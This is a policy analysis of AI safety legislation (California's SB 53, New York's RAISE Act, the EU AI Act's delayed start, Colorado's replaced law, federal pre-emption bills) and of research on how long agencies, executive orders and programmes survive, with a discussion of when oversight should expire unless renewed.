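Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect three months later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold as Biden's Order 14110. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. Each must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe,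 how it reduces that risk and how it protects the model from theft.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators change it. Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that the governor regularly agrees to sign bills only if lawmakers immediately amend them as requested, and that technology companies had pressed their views aggressively.

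Until Hochul signed the bill, the default was no law in New York, so the bill's supporters had to accept her terms or risk a veto. She signed the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki. New York now requires frameworks and transparency reports identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

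| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| End date | None | None |

Neither law needs renewal, but both could become outdated. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers SB 53 covers. If the legislature ignores the recommendations, the old definitions stay. New York gave its new office the power to write rules, so officials there can update some requirements, or loosen them, without a new law.

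The RAISE Act has no enforcement record yet, and little is public about the enforcement of California's SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against acting harmfully on their own. OpenAI denied any violation, saying the safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods, but it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

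Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not take its complaint to court. Developers report safety incidents confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose first yearly summary is due in January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many reports the state has received or whether it has acted on them.

### What a company can still change

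SB 53 requires each large developer to follow its own framework but mostly leaves the content to the developer. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. It also may not make false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework.

Suppose a framework promises a two-week test for hacking ability before each release, and the company wants to release a model after three days of testing. Under a voluntary policy, managers could skip the rest of the test without telling anyone. Under SB 53, they would first have to change the framework, then publish and justify the change within 30 days. If they cut the test short without changing the framework, the company could face a penalty. The law therefore makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore a promise, but still lets it withdraw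 the promise openly.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, almost two months after California's SB 53 took effect. It had published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for that law in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A developer can thus put what the law requires in one document and its more ambitious promises in another, which it is free to rewrite.

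The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project depended on a few words in a document OpenAI had written itself, and its lawyers will probably read the next version more carefully. SB 53 limits this somewhat by listing topics that every framework must cover, so a company cannot delete its framework or leave out a topic such as the theft of model weights.

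Companies have little reason to fight a duty that barely goes beyond what they already do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2024, a year before signing SB 53. If SB 53 lasts, its modest demands may be part of the reason, along with the difficulty of repealing it.

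### Europe's start date

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 1, 2024, but its duties begin in stages. It bans a few uses of AI and regulates *high-risk* ones, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and arrange for human oversight. These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into products such as machinery.

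A future start date works like a sunset clause in reverse, because opponents of a duty have to pass a law before a fixed day to stop it. In the EU, that takes a proposal from the European Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, which is at least 15 of the 27 member governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk duties would begin some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards were ready, and by a set date even without that confirmation. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, reports that the Council gave its final approval on June 29, 2026, and that the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24. It entered into force on July 27, six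 days before the deadline.

| Duties | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Enforcement powers of national authorities | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent | None | December 2, 2026 |

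The main public reason for the delay was that the committee writing the standards, which explain how a company can show that it complies, had not finished. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the new dates give the committee time to finish. Even people who wanted strict rules could accept that companies should not have to meet requirements nobody had yet spelled out. That probably helped the bill get through Parliament and the Council in about eight months, which is quick for an EU law.

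The two institutions also added duties to the bill. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists new prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. Legislators tend to add provisions to a bill that must pass by a certain day, as they did with the American funding bills, and in this case the additions strengthened the act.

The delay will have some lasting effects, because a later start date leaves more systems exempt. Under the original act, a high-risk system already on the market before the start date was exempt unless its maker later changed the design significantly, though systems that public authorities use had a separate deadline. If the standards are late again, the duties will still begin in December 2027 unless the Commission, Parliament and the Council agree on another delay.

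The Omnibus left in place the duties on developers of general-purpose models such as chatbots, which have applied since August 2025. Much of the act's other enforcement depends on national authorities, which member states were supposed to appoint by August 2025. Many missed that date. Data Protection Report notes that in practice enforcement can begin only once a country has set up its authority. A government that dislikes the act could therefore weaken it at home by delaying that step, without winning a vote in Brussels, although the Commission can take the government to court for breaking EU law.

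### Powers that renew themselves

One part of the AI Act does have an expiry date, but it is renewed by default. This is the Commission's power to amend certain provisions by *delegated act*, a measure that changes details of a law without the full legislative process. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list this way, or change the amount of computing above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk".

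Article 97 gives the Commission these powers for five years from August 1, 2024. They then extend automatically for further five-year periods unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before a period ends. The Commission must report on its use of the powers at least nine months before the end. For the first period, the report is due by around the start of November 2028 and any objection by around the start of May 2029.

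Either institution can stop the extension alone, so each has as much power to end the delegation as it would if both had to vote for renewal. The two rules give different results when the institutions are too busy to consider the extension. Suppose Parliament and the Council each favour the extension with probability 0.9 and each consider it with probability 0.5, all independently. If both had to vote for renewal, the powers would survive with probability 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. Under Article 97, each institution objects only if it considers the extension and opposes it, which has a probability of 0.05, so the powers survive with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. If both institutions always considered the extension, the probability would be 0.81 under either rule.

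The Commission's report also makes it more likely that somebody considers whether the powers should continue. Article 97 thus provides a regular review, one of the benefits people seek from a sunset clause, without the risk that the powers lapse because legislators are too busy to renew them.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the powers at any time, and either can block a particular delegated act, normally within three months. The US Congress could not copy this arrangement directly, because under the Supreme Court's 1983 decision one chamber cannot override the executive by itself. If the EU powers ended, the AI Act would stay in force, but every change to its thresholds would need a new law, which would make the act much more likely to drift.

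### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that opposed weakening the law.

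The law was due to take effect in February 2026, which left almost two years to change it. Legislators tried to amend it in their regular 2025 session and failed. In a special session that August they again could not agree on a rewrite, and instead delayed the effective date to June 30, 2026. The law's substance was still unchanged, but its opponents had gained another legislative session in which to amend it.

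In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case. A federal court temporarily halted enforcement on April 27, according to Compliance Hub, but did not decide whether the law was valid. Within weeks the legislature voted to replace the act, 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on May 14, so the 2024 act "will not take effect" (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

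The replacement starts on January 1, 2027. It drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies that use automated tools for important decisions about people must still disclose this and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. Compliance Hub notes that the legislature does not return until January 11, so legislators could postpone the new law only in a special session. A court could also delay it, and when Polis signed the law, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's pending case might do so.

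Colorado's constitution gives each chamber and the governor a separate say on a bill, but Democrats controlled all three throughout. Their views were close enough that, once those views had shifted, they could act almost as one veto player, in Tsebelis's terms. The lopsided votes suggest that by May 2026 few legislators wanted the original law to take effect.

The 2024 act also had no beneficiaries yet. Nobody had received a notice under it, no company had paid for a compliance system it wanted competitors to match, and no official had a caseload to defend. A law is probably easiest to undo after it is signed but before it takes effect. That period was three months for SB 53 and, with the delay, more than two years for Colorado's act.

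Colorado's act also differed from SB 53 in whom it covered, which may matter more. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on a handful of AI developers, whereas Colorado's duties would also have covered employers, banks, insurers and hospitals that used AI. That gave the act many more opponents, spread across every legislator's district.

### Overriding the states from Washington

Similar laws in several states protect a safety duty against repeal in any one of them. If California repealed SB 53, a developer operating in New York would still need a framework there. The Illinois legislature passed a similar bill in 2026. But a single federal law could override all three.

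Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists President Trump's attempts to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order telling the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

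EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but it can make one costly to keep. A state that fears losing federal money may amend its law before any court rules. The Justice Department's support for xAI added to the pressure on Colorado's legislators.

### Three years of pre-emption

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft, would have written the federal testing centre into law. It would also have temporarily barred states from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and laws that apply to everyone, such as those on fraud, would have stayed in force.

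The draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to a document from Trahan's office described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. In return, federal law would have required large developers to publish and follow a framework, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and to hire licensed auditors.

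The draft's ban on state laws and its federal duties would have ended three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The ban would have taken effect immediately, but developers would have had up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. If the draft had become law on January 1, 2027, California would have lost the power to require a framework that day, and the federal requirement might not have begun until January 1, 2028. In that case, the federal requirement would have lasted only two years before ending on January 1, 2030.

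The draft does not say what would happen to state laws afterwards. Pre-emption normally suspends a state law without repealing it. In 1886 the Supreme Court held that a Louisiana insolvency law displaced by a federal bankruptcy act applied again once Congress repealed that act, without the state having to pass it again. On that reasoning, SB 53 would come back into force by default in 2030. A state law passed during the three years would be in a weaker position. The draft also forbids states to "establish" such laws, so a court might decide that the law had never been valid.

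Even a revived law might not work well at first. California would have gone three years without receiving incident reports or updating its definitions, and New York might have closed its new office or given the staff other work.

The ban on state laws and the federal duties would have expired on the same date, so companies that wanted one national rule and people who wanted the federal audits to continue would both have needed Congress to act again by 2030. That might have produced a joint renewal. But each section had its own expiry clause, so Congress could also have renewed the ban and let the duties lapse.

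Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the draft turned a floor for AI rules into "a federal ceiling". The Institute for Law & AI concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

### The bill after the draft

On July 23 the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets, although "new" could be read as exempting existing duties.

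The summary mentions no end date for this ban. A permanent ban would reverse the default in the June draft. States that wanted their powers back would need Congress to repeal the ban, instead of waiting three years for it to expire. The bill would also let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds that decide which developers it covers. The summary mentions no power to lower them, so officials could narrow the law's reach but might need Congress to widen it.

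The bill puts the burden of action on the government for emergency orders. The commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The secretary would have to make a new finding of danger each time to keep the restriction in place. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds.

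The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will expire when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

Democrats won control of both chambers in November (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). On November 19 Trahan published an outline for a revised bill based on *floor pre-emption*, under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". A developer could sue over that question in every state with its own rules.

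Trump can still veto bills until January 2029, and in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A bill setting strict federal minimums could therefore face a veto, while a bill limiting how strict state laws can be would need votes from Democrats, who have mostly opposed such limits. Either bill would also need 60 votes in the Senate. If neither passes, SB 53 stays in force and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1.

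## Do mechanisms that need renewal die sooner?

Mechanisms that need renewal probably do end sooner, but nobody has measured the effect of the renewal requirement by itself. American agencies meant to be temporary have closed at roughly four times the rate of other agencies, but some closed because they had finished their work.

The laws and bodies described so far are a poor sample for this question, because many of them attracted attention only when something went wrong. Political scientists have tried to avoid that problem by counting whole populations, such as every federal agency founded in a period or every executive order.

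### Counting lifetimes that have not ended

It is hard to say how long agencies last when many are still open. Suppose a researcher follows five AI testing offices that opened in different years and stops collecting data on all of them on the same day.

| Office | Age when last observed | State on that day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 years | Closed |
| B | 4 years | Closed |
| C | 5 years | Open |
| D | 7 years | Closed |
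| E | 10 years | Open |

The three closed offices lasted 4.3 years on average, but that figure leaves out C and E, which are still open. Treating them as if they had closed on the last day raises the average to 5.6 years, which is also too low. Statisticians call the records of C and E *censored*, because the researcher knows only that C lasted at least five years and E at least ten.

*Survival analysis* is a set of methods for using censored records without guessing how they end. Its basic measure is the *hazard rate*, the chance that something ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. One of the five offices closes at age two, and one of the remaining four closes at age four. Office C then leaves the count, because nobody knows what happened to it after age five. D closes at age seven, when it is one of two offices still under observation. The estimated chance of lasting more than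 seven years is therefore 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 30%. Counting C as still open would give 40%.

Researchers can then estimate what raises or lowers the hazard. Small differences in the yearly hazard add up over time. If it is 10% instead of 5%, a mechanism's chance of lasting ten years falls from 60% to 35%.

### How often federal agencies close

In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman examined 421 federal agencies and found that only 27 had ended. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, explained that this count made agencies look too durable because Kaufman included only those that existed in 1923 or 1973. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1960 would not appear in his data.

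Lewis instead listed the administrative agencies created between 1946 and 1997, using the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of agencies that have ended. He left out advisory commissions, bodies shared with other countries, and educational and research institutions. An agency counted as terminated if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone did not count, nor did moving a whole agency into a larger one.

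About 59% of these agencies had ended by the close of 1997. The article's headline figure is 62%, but its underlying count is 251 of 426 (59%), and Lewis's later work gives 250 of 423 (also 59%). The 62% seems to come from subtracting from 100% the 38% of agencies that Lewis reports as censored. The data cover about 6,500 agency-years, so roughly 4% of agencies ended in an average year.

An agency's hazard was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency as when the parties shared power. The largest increase, 236%, came when full control passed from one party to the other. That would raise a 3% yearly risk to about 10%.

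This fits the earlier point that a permanent statute is safest when its opponents rarely control every veto point at once. In American politics, opponents control all of them fairly often.

### Statutes and executive decisions

Congress created some of these agencies by statute, while presidents and department heads created others. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) estimated that an agency created by statute was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to last 15 years than one created by executive action, and 20 to 30 points more likely to last 50 years.

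That result is about veto points rather than expiry dates, since most agencies continue by default however they began. The AI testing centre has no founding statute, so the estimate gives some support to the members of Congress who want to write one. It is less relevant to a statute that would expire after five years.

The difficulty of repeal may not fully explain why some agencies last longer. Agencies whose leaders served fixed terms had about a 35% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 25% for other agencies. Rules that limited how many leaders could come from one party more than doubled the chance. Neither feature makes an agency much harder to abolish. Lewis argues that both limit the president's influence, which keeps the agency's policies closer to what Congress wants and gives Congress less reason to close it. He assumed this link rather than measuring it, because no measure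 of policy covered all the agencies.

### Temporary agencies and a reversed default

Lewis also recorded which agencies were temporary, which is the closest his data come to testing expiry dates. An agency counted as temporary if its founding documents said so, or if its creators gave it a limited task such as dealing with a war or an economic crisis. Temporary agencies had about 3.7 times the hazard of otherwise similar ones in the 2002 estimates, and 4.4 times in the 2004 estimates. Lewis's sample sizes imply that only about 20 agencies were temporary, of which 18 had ended by 1997, compared with 233 of the other 403.

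The category mixes bodies that have a task they can finish with bodies whose work is ongoing. The Resolution Trust Corporation was created to sell off the assets of failed savings banks, and it closed once it had largely done so. An AI testing office would have work to do as long as companies kept releasing new models. If it closed on its expiry date, work that somebody still needed would probably stop.

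A second clue comes from a law on government reorganization. For much of the period from 1945 to the early 1980s, Congress let presidents propose plans to abolish or merge agencies. A plan took effect after a set time unless Congress blocked it, and Congress could not amend it. An agency's defenders therefore had to organize a vote to save it, much as they would under a sunset clause. Congress exempted cabinet departments from these plans, and in some years independent regulatory agencies too. Abolishing an exempt department or agency required a new law.

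In the 2004 estimates, agencies that were exempt at some point had about a tenth of the hazard of the others, a much larger difference than between statutes and executive action. But the only exempt agency in the data that ended was the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, and Lewis warns that so few endings could exaggerate the estimate. Cabinet departments are also large and have powerful supporters, so most of them would probably have lasted under either rule.

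### The risk at different ages

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that bureaus become more secure as they age, because they build up groups of supporters. Other theories imply that agencies become more vulnerable over time, because the coalition that creates an agency is strongest at the start and later breaks up.

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) tested both ideas on a revised version of the same data without the temporary agencies. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 227 (57%) had ended. The hazard of termination started low, rose to a peak and then fell. The peak came at about five years in the raw data and between five and twelve years in the fuller models.

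They attribute the pattern to slow learning. Politicians hear about most agencies only after a scandal or a serious failure. Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989, for example, after the savings and loan crisis. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so in their model a politician waits until the evidence against it clearly outweighs the cost of closing it. A new agency has no record yet, so its risk of being closed is low. Over the next few years, politicians identify the worst agencies and close them. Most of those that remain have shown that they work tolerably well, and their risk falls.

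The evidence for the later decline is stronger than the evidence for the early rise. In the model that made the fewest assumptions about the shape of the curve, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the first and fifth years about one time in ten. Carpenter and Lewis got a clearer result from models that assumed a smooth curve.

Nearly all AI oversight is young, so age matters when we judge it. The American testing centre turned three in November 2026, and California's SB 53 has been in effect for less than a year. If they follow the pattern in these data, both could still be approaching the years when they are most likely to end. A researcher who compared them with an agency from the 1970s would also confuse the effect of age with the effect of the default.

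### Why most executive orders are never revoked

Executive orders seem to be much more durable than agencies. Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) used survival analysis on orders from 1937 to 2013 and found that an order's lifetime depended on its features and the political climate it later faced. It also found that orders issued during conflict between the branches of government lasted longer. Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* attributes this to the higher quality of those orders and the wider agreement behind them.

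In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky corrected these data and extended them to 2021. Later presidents had revoked about 1,600 of the roughly 6,500 orders, so about 75% had never been revoked. The revocation of Biden's Order 14110 was therefore unusual.

But many of the surviving orders no longer have any practical effect. An order that exempted one official from compulsory retirement took full effect immediately, and no later president has any reason to revoke it. It stays in force on paper and counts as evidence that executive orders last.

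This problem can be large. In 1986, President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders with a single new one, and his White House described them all as "obsolete or inactive". Those revocations make up about 23% of the total in Thrower's data. A researcher would have counted the orders as survivors until Reagan signed the new one and as failures afterward, although almost nothing in the government had changed. Leaving out the 1986 order weakens Thrower's main results.

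Lowande and Poznansky also found that many of the estimated political effects could be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on which other factors the model included. The most reliable result was that presidents tend to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with. Presidents revoked 30% of the orders whose effects they could easily undo and 21% of those whose effects were hard to reverse, such as orders to sell property. An order for officials to keep testing AI models would belong to the first group.

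An order may also gain defenders among the groups it helps. *Persistent unilateral action*, a formal model of the presidency, suggests that a sympathetic president can use an order to help a weak interest group, which may then soften the opposition to the policy. None of this research compares orders that expire with orders that don't, because nearly all executive orders continue by default.

### Federal programmes

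An agency can stay open while Congress closes the programmes it runs. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, therefore followed programmes instead of agencies, and found that Congress often ended or restructured them. A programme was most at risk when the balance of parties in Congress differed greatly from when the programme began. According to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, the study covered all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, and programme deaths jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration.

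Summarizing the findings in an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of dying or changing substantially in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 34% to 40% of programmes would do so within ten years. Patashnik thinks people believe programmes last forever because they notice the famous survivors, such as Social Security, and forget the dull ones that ended.

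The agency and programme data show that permanent legal status offers limited protection, but not how much worse the same agencies and programmes would have done if they had needed renewal.

### Who gets an expiry date

Whether an office gets an expiry date depends partly on how much political support it has. Supporters of a controversial office may accept one to win the last few votes they need, a concession that a popular office may not require. Scheffler (2024) describes "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs" in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Its drafters made choices that helped to pass the law but made it easier to undo, and Congress or the courts later removed or cut back several important parts.

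If legislatures mostly give expiry dates to contested offices, offices with expiry dates will die sooner on average even if the dates have no effect. Suppose a legislature creates 100 contested offices and 100 popular ones. With or without an expiry date, half of the contested offices and 90% of the popular ones last ten years. The legislature gives expiry dates to 80 of the contested offices and 20 of the popular ones. Then 58% of the offices with expiry dates last ten years, compared with 82% of those without.

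| | With an expiry date | Without an expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Contested offices that last ten years | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| Popular offices that last ten years | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 |
| All offices that last ten years | 58 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

Expiry dates have no effect on survival in this example, but a researcher who looked only at the totals would conclude that they reduce it by 24 percentage points. The researcher could catch the mistake by comparing contested offices with each other, but would need a good measure of how contested each office was when it was created. Most of these studies use party control, which is a rough substitute.

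The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Legislators sometimes put expiry dates on powers whose strength worries them, as with Section 702 surveillance. Agencies that hold such powers usually have influential allies who can help get them renewed. A study with many such cases would make renewal look easier than it would be for a small testing office. Texas avoids some of this selection by setting expiry dates for most of its agencies, but that leaves few similar Texas agencies without dates for comparison.

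### What counts as an ending

Lewis's figures count mergers as terminations. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it dissolved four smaller narcotics agencies, and these count as four terminations even though drug enforcement became stronger. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 but gave its remaining functions to a new board. Lewis notes that other agencies take over the work in almost all cases. So the 59% applies to organizations, and the share of government functions that ended must be far smaller.

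The same definition counts a body as surviving if it changes or stops working without closing. Under Lewis's definition, the AI testing centre would count as a single agency that has survived since 2023, because it stayed inside NIST when its name and priorities changed. The Federal Election Commission, which is in Lewis's data, would count as surviving throughout its months without a quorum.

Carpenter and Lewis considered this problem and decided not to measure cases in which politicians leave an agency in place but deprive it of money. They argued that such cases are rare and often lead to formal closure anyway. That may be true of federal agencies in general, but it is harder to accept for small oversight commissions, which have often been stopped by a lack of members since 2008. The two definitions can also give different results for the same body. Lewis counts the Office of Technology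 Assessment as having ended in 1995, although its statute is still in force.

The missing data on whether bodies still work are probably the most important for oversight. A permanent body is more likely to continue to exist formally after it has stopped working, because nobody has to decide whether to renew it. Studies of formal survival will therefore tend to exaggerate the advantage of permanence.

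### A comparison that would isolate the default

In the cleanest test, a legislature would create many similar offices with the same powers and budgets, then draw lots to decide which of them expire after five years unless renewed. Random assignment would spread the contested offices evenly between the two groups, so any later difference in survival would be due to the expiry dates.

Researchers would have to follow the offices through several renewal dates and at least one change in the ruling party. Each year they would record each office's legal status, staff, spending, inspections and published reports. They would count mergers separately and check whether the receiving agency kept doing the office's work. They would also record whether an office ended by a lapse or by a vote, because a higher closure rate would be less worrying if legislators had examined the closed offices and found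 them useless.

No legislature is likely to hold such a lottery, but American states offer a fairly close substitute. Most adopted the sunset laws described earlier, some later dropped them, and many license the same occupations. A researcher could check, for example, whether states closed their barber licensing boards more often after adopting a sunset law than states without one did. If the expiry dates themselves caused closures, the rate should fall again in states that dropped the law.

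Each sunset law set expiry dates for many boards at once, so legislators had less chance to single out the unpopular ones. But states chose whether to pass a sunset law, and those that did may already have wanted fewer boards. Comparing boards in the same state that were due to expire in different years would reduce this bias, provided the legislature had not scheduled the weakest boards first.

Suppose 90% of permanent offices and 80% of expiring ones lasted ten years. Even if a perfect lottery decided which offices were permanent, researchers would need about 200 in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The world has far fewer AI testing institutes than that, so evidence about the default's effect will have to come mainly from other kinds of agency.

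## When should oversight expire unless renewed?

An expiry date suits a power that could do serious damage if it stayed in force by mistake, such as a power to collect private records in an emergency. It suits an office that tests AI models and publishes the results less well, because the public usually loses more if such an office closes by accident than if it stays open a few years too long. The survival data are not enough to make this choice, which depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

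Suppose a legislature passes ten AI safety laws, of which eight turn out to be useful and two wasteful. When a law comes up for a decision, the legislature is too busy to act 30% of the time. If all ten laws expire unless renewed, it loses 2.4 useful laws on average. If all ten continue unless repealed, it keeps 0.6 wasteful ones. Expiry is then the better default only if a wasteful law does more than four times as much harm as a useful law does good. The ratio would still be four if the legislature were too busy 60% of the time, because both mistakes would become twice as common.

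### Learning from a trial

In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier recommends sunset clauses to stop AI laws from staying in force after they become outdated. Frazier's example of a sensible rule that has become outdated is the American requirement that truck drivers who stop on the road set out warning triangles near the vehicle. The rule still applies to driverless trucks, which have nobody on board to do this.

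Gersen argues that legislatures should generally prefer temporary laws when they respond to a newly recognized risk. They know least about the risk at that point, and alarm may lead them to overreact. By the renewal date they will have seen how the law works. Ranchordás (2015) similarly recommends temporary rules for innovative products whose effects regulators cannot yet predict, with regulators testing and reviewing the rules systematically.

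But a legislature can learn from a permanent law and amend it at any time. An expiry date helps only if it makes legislators look at evidence they would otherwise ignore. Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting legislation* that sunset provisions lack the benefits their supporters claim and harm the political process. The Texas reviews changed many agencies, but a permanent staff spent months on each review. Congress had no such staff for the 2015 information-sharing law and extended it unchanged. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) notes in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* that there are few empirical studies of temporary laws despite growing interest in them.

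An expiry date can also distort the trial. Suppose a law requires developers to admit government testers for three years. A developer that expects the law to lapse will spend as little as it can on giving testers access, and good testers will hesitate to join an office that may soon close. If a quarter of the office's forty staff leave in each of the last two years and nobody replaces them, legislators debating renewal will judge the value of testing by the work of an office with only 22 or 23 people left.

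The American tax credit for wind power shows how strongly businesses can react to uncertain renewal. Congress repeatedly let the credit expire before reviving it, and new wind capacity fell by roughly three-quarters or more in 2000, 2002 and 2004, after the credit had expired. Some of each drop occurred because builders had hurried to finish projects before the deadline.

A temporary law can have lasting benefits, though. *After the sunset* argues that such a law can affect behaviour after it expires, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. A developer that built good testing tools to comply with a temporary law might well keep using them, but it would have less reason to keep letting outsiders check the results.

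Frazier also proposes *sunrise clauses*, under which a law takes effect only after the regulator has shown it can enforce the law. California's privacy agency fell behind on its deadlines for writing rules, and a sunrise clause would have kept companies from facing duties that nobody had yet explained. However, legislators who dislike an AI law could use such a clause to stop it by doing nothing, since a regulator they never fund would never be ready. They couldn't do this if the law also had a date by which it took effect even if the regulator wasn't ready, like the one the European Commission proposed for its high-risk AI rules.

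### What an expiry date can buy

Supporters of a contested law may need an expiry date to get it passed. In May 1994 the US House of Representatives voted 216 to 214 to ban many semi-automatic guns known as assault weapons. The ban became law that September with a ten-year limit, which its supporters accepted as part of a compromise. The House vote was so close that almost any concession might have changed the result.

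In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add an extension of the federal assault weapons ban to a bill that protected gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's own supporters then turned against it, and the Senate rejected it by 90 votes to 8. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but Congress never sent him one, and the ban expired in September.

The expiry date gave supporters of the 1994 ban ten years of a law they might not otherwise have had, but if a permanent ban would have passed, they gave up a law that opponents would have struggled to repeal. It is also unclear whether H.R. 9363, which would establish the federal AI testing centre for five years, needs an end date to pass. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously, so few members there seem to have needed an end date to persuade them, although one might win votes on the House floor.

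Opponents who accept such a compromise also take a risk. Frazier warns that legislators may win them over by promising a faithful review, then make the law permanent after a poor one.

### Powers that are hard to take back

Surveillance provides a good example of a useful expiry date. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress passed Section 215, which widened the government's power to demand business records, and later renewed it several times. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the government was using Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In November 2014 a bill to stop this won 58 votes in the Senate, two fewer than it needed to overcome a filibuster.

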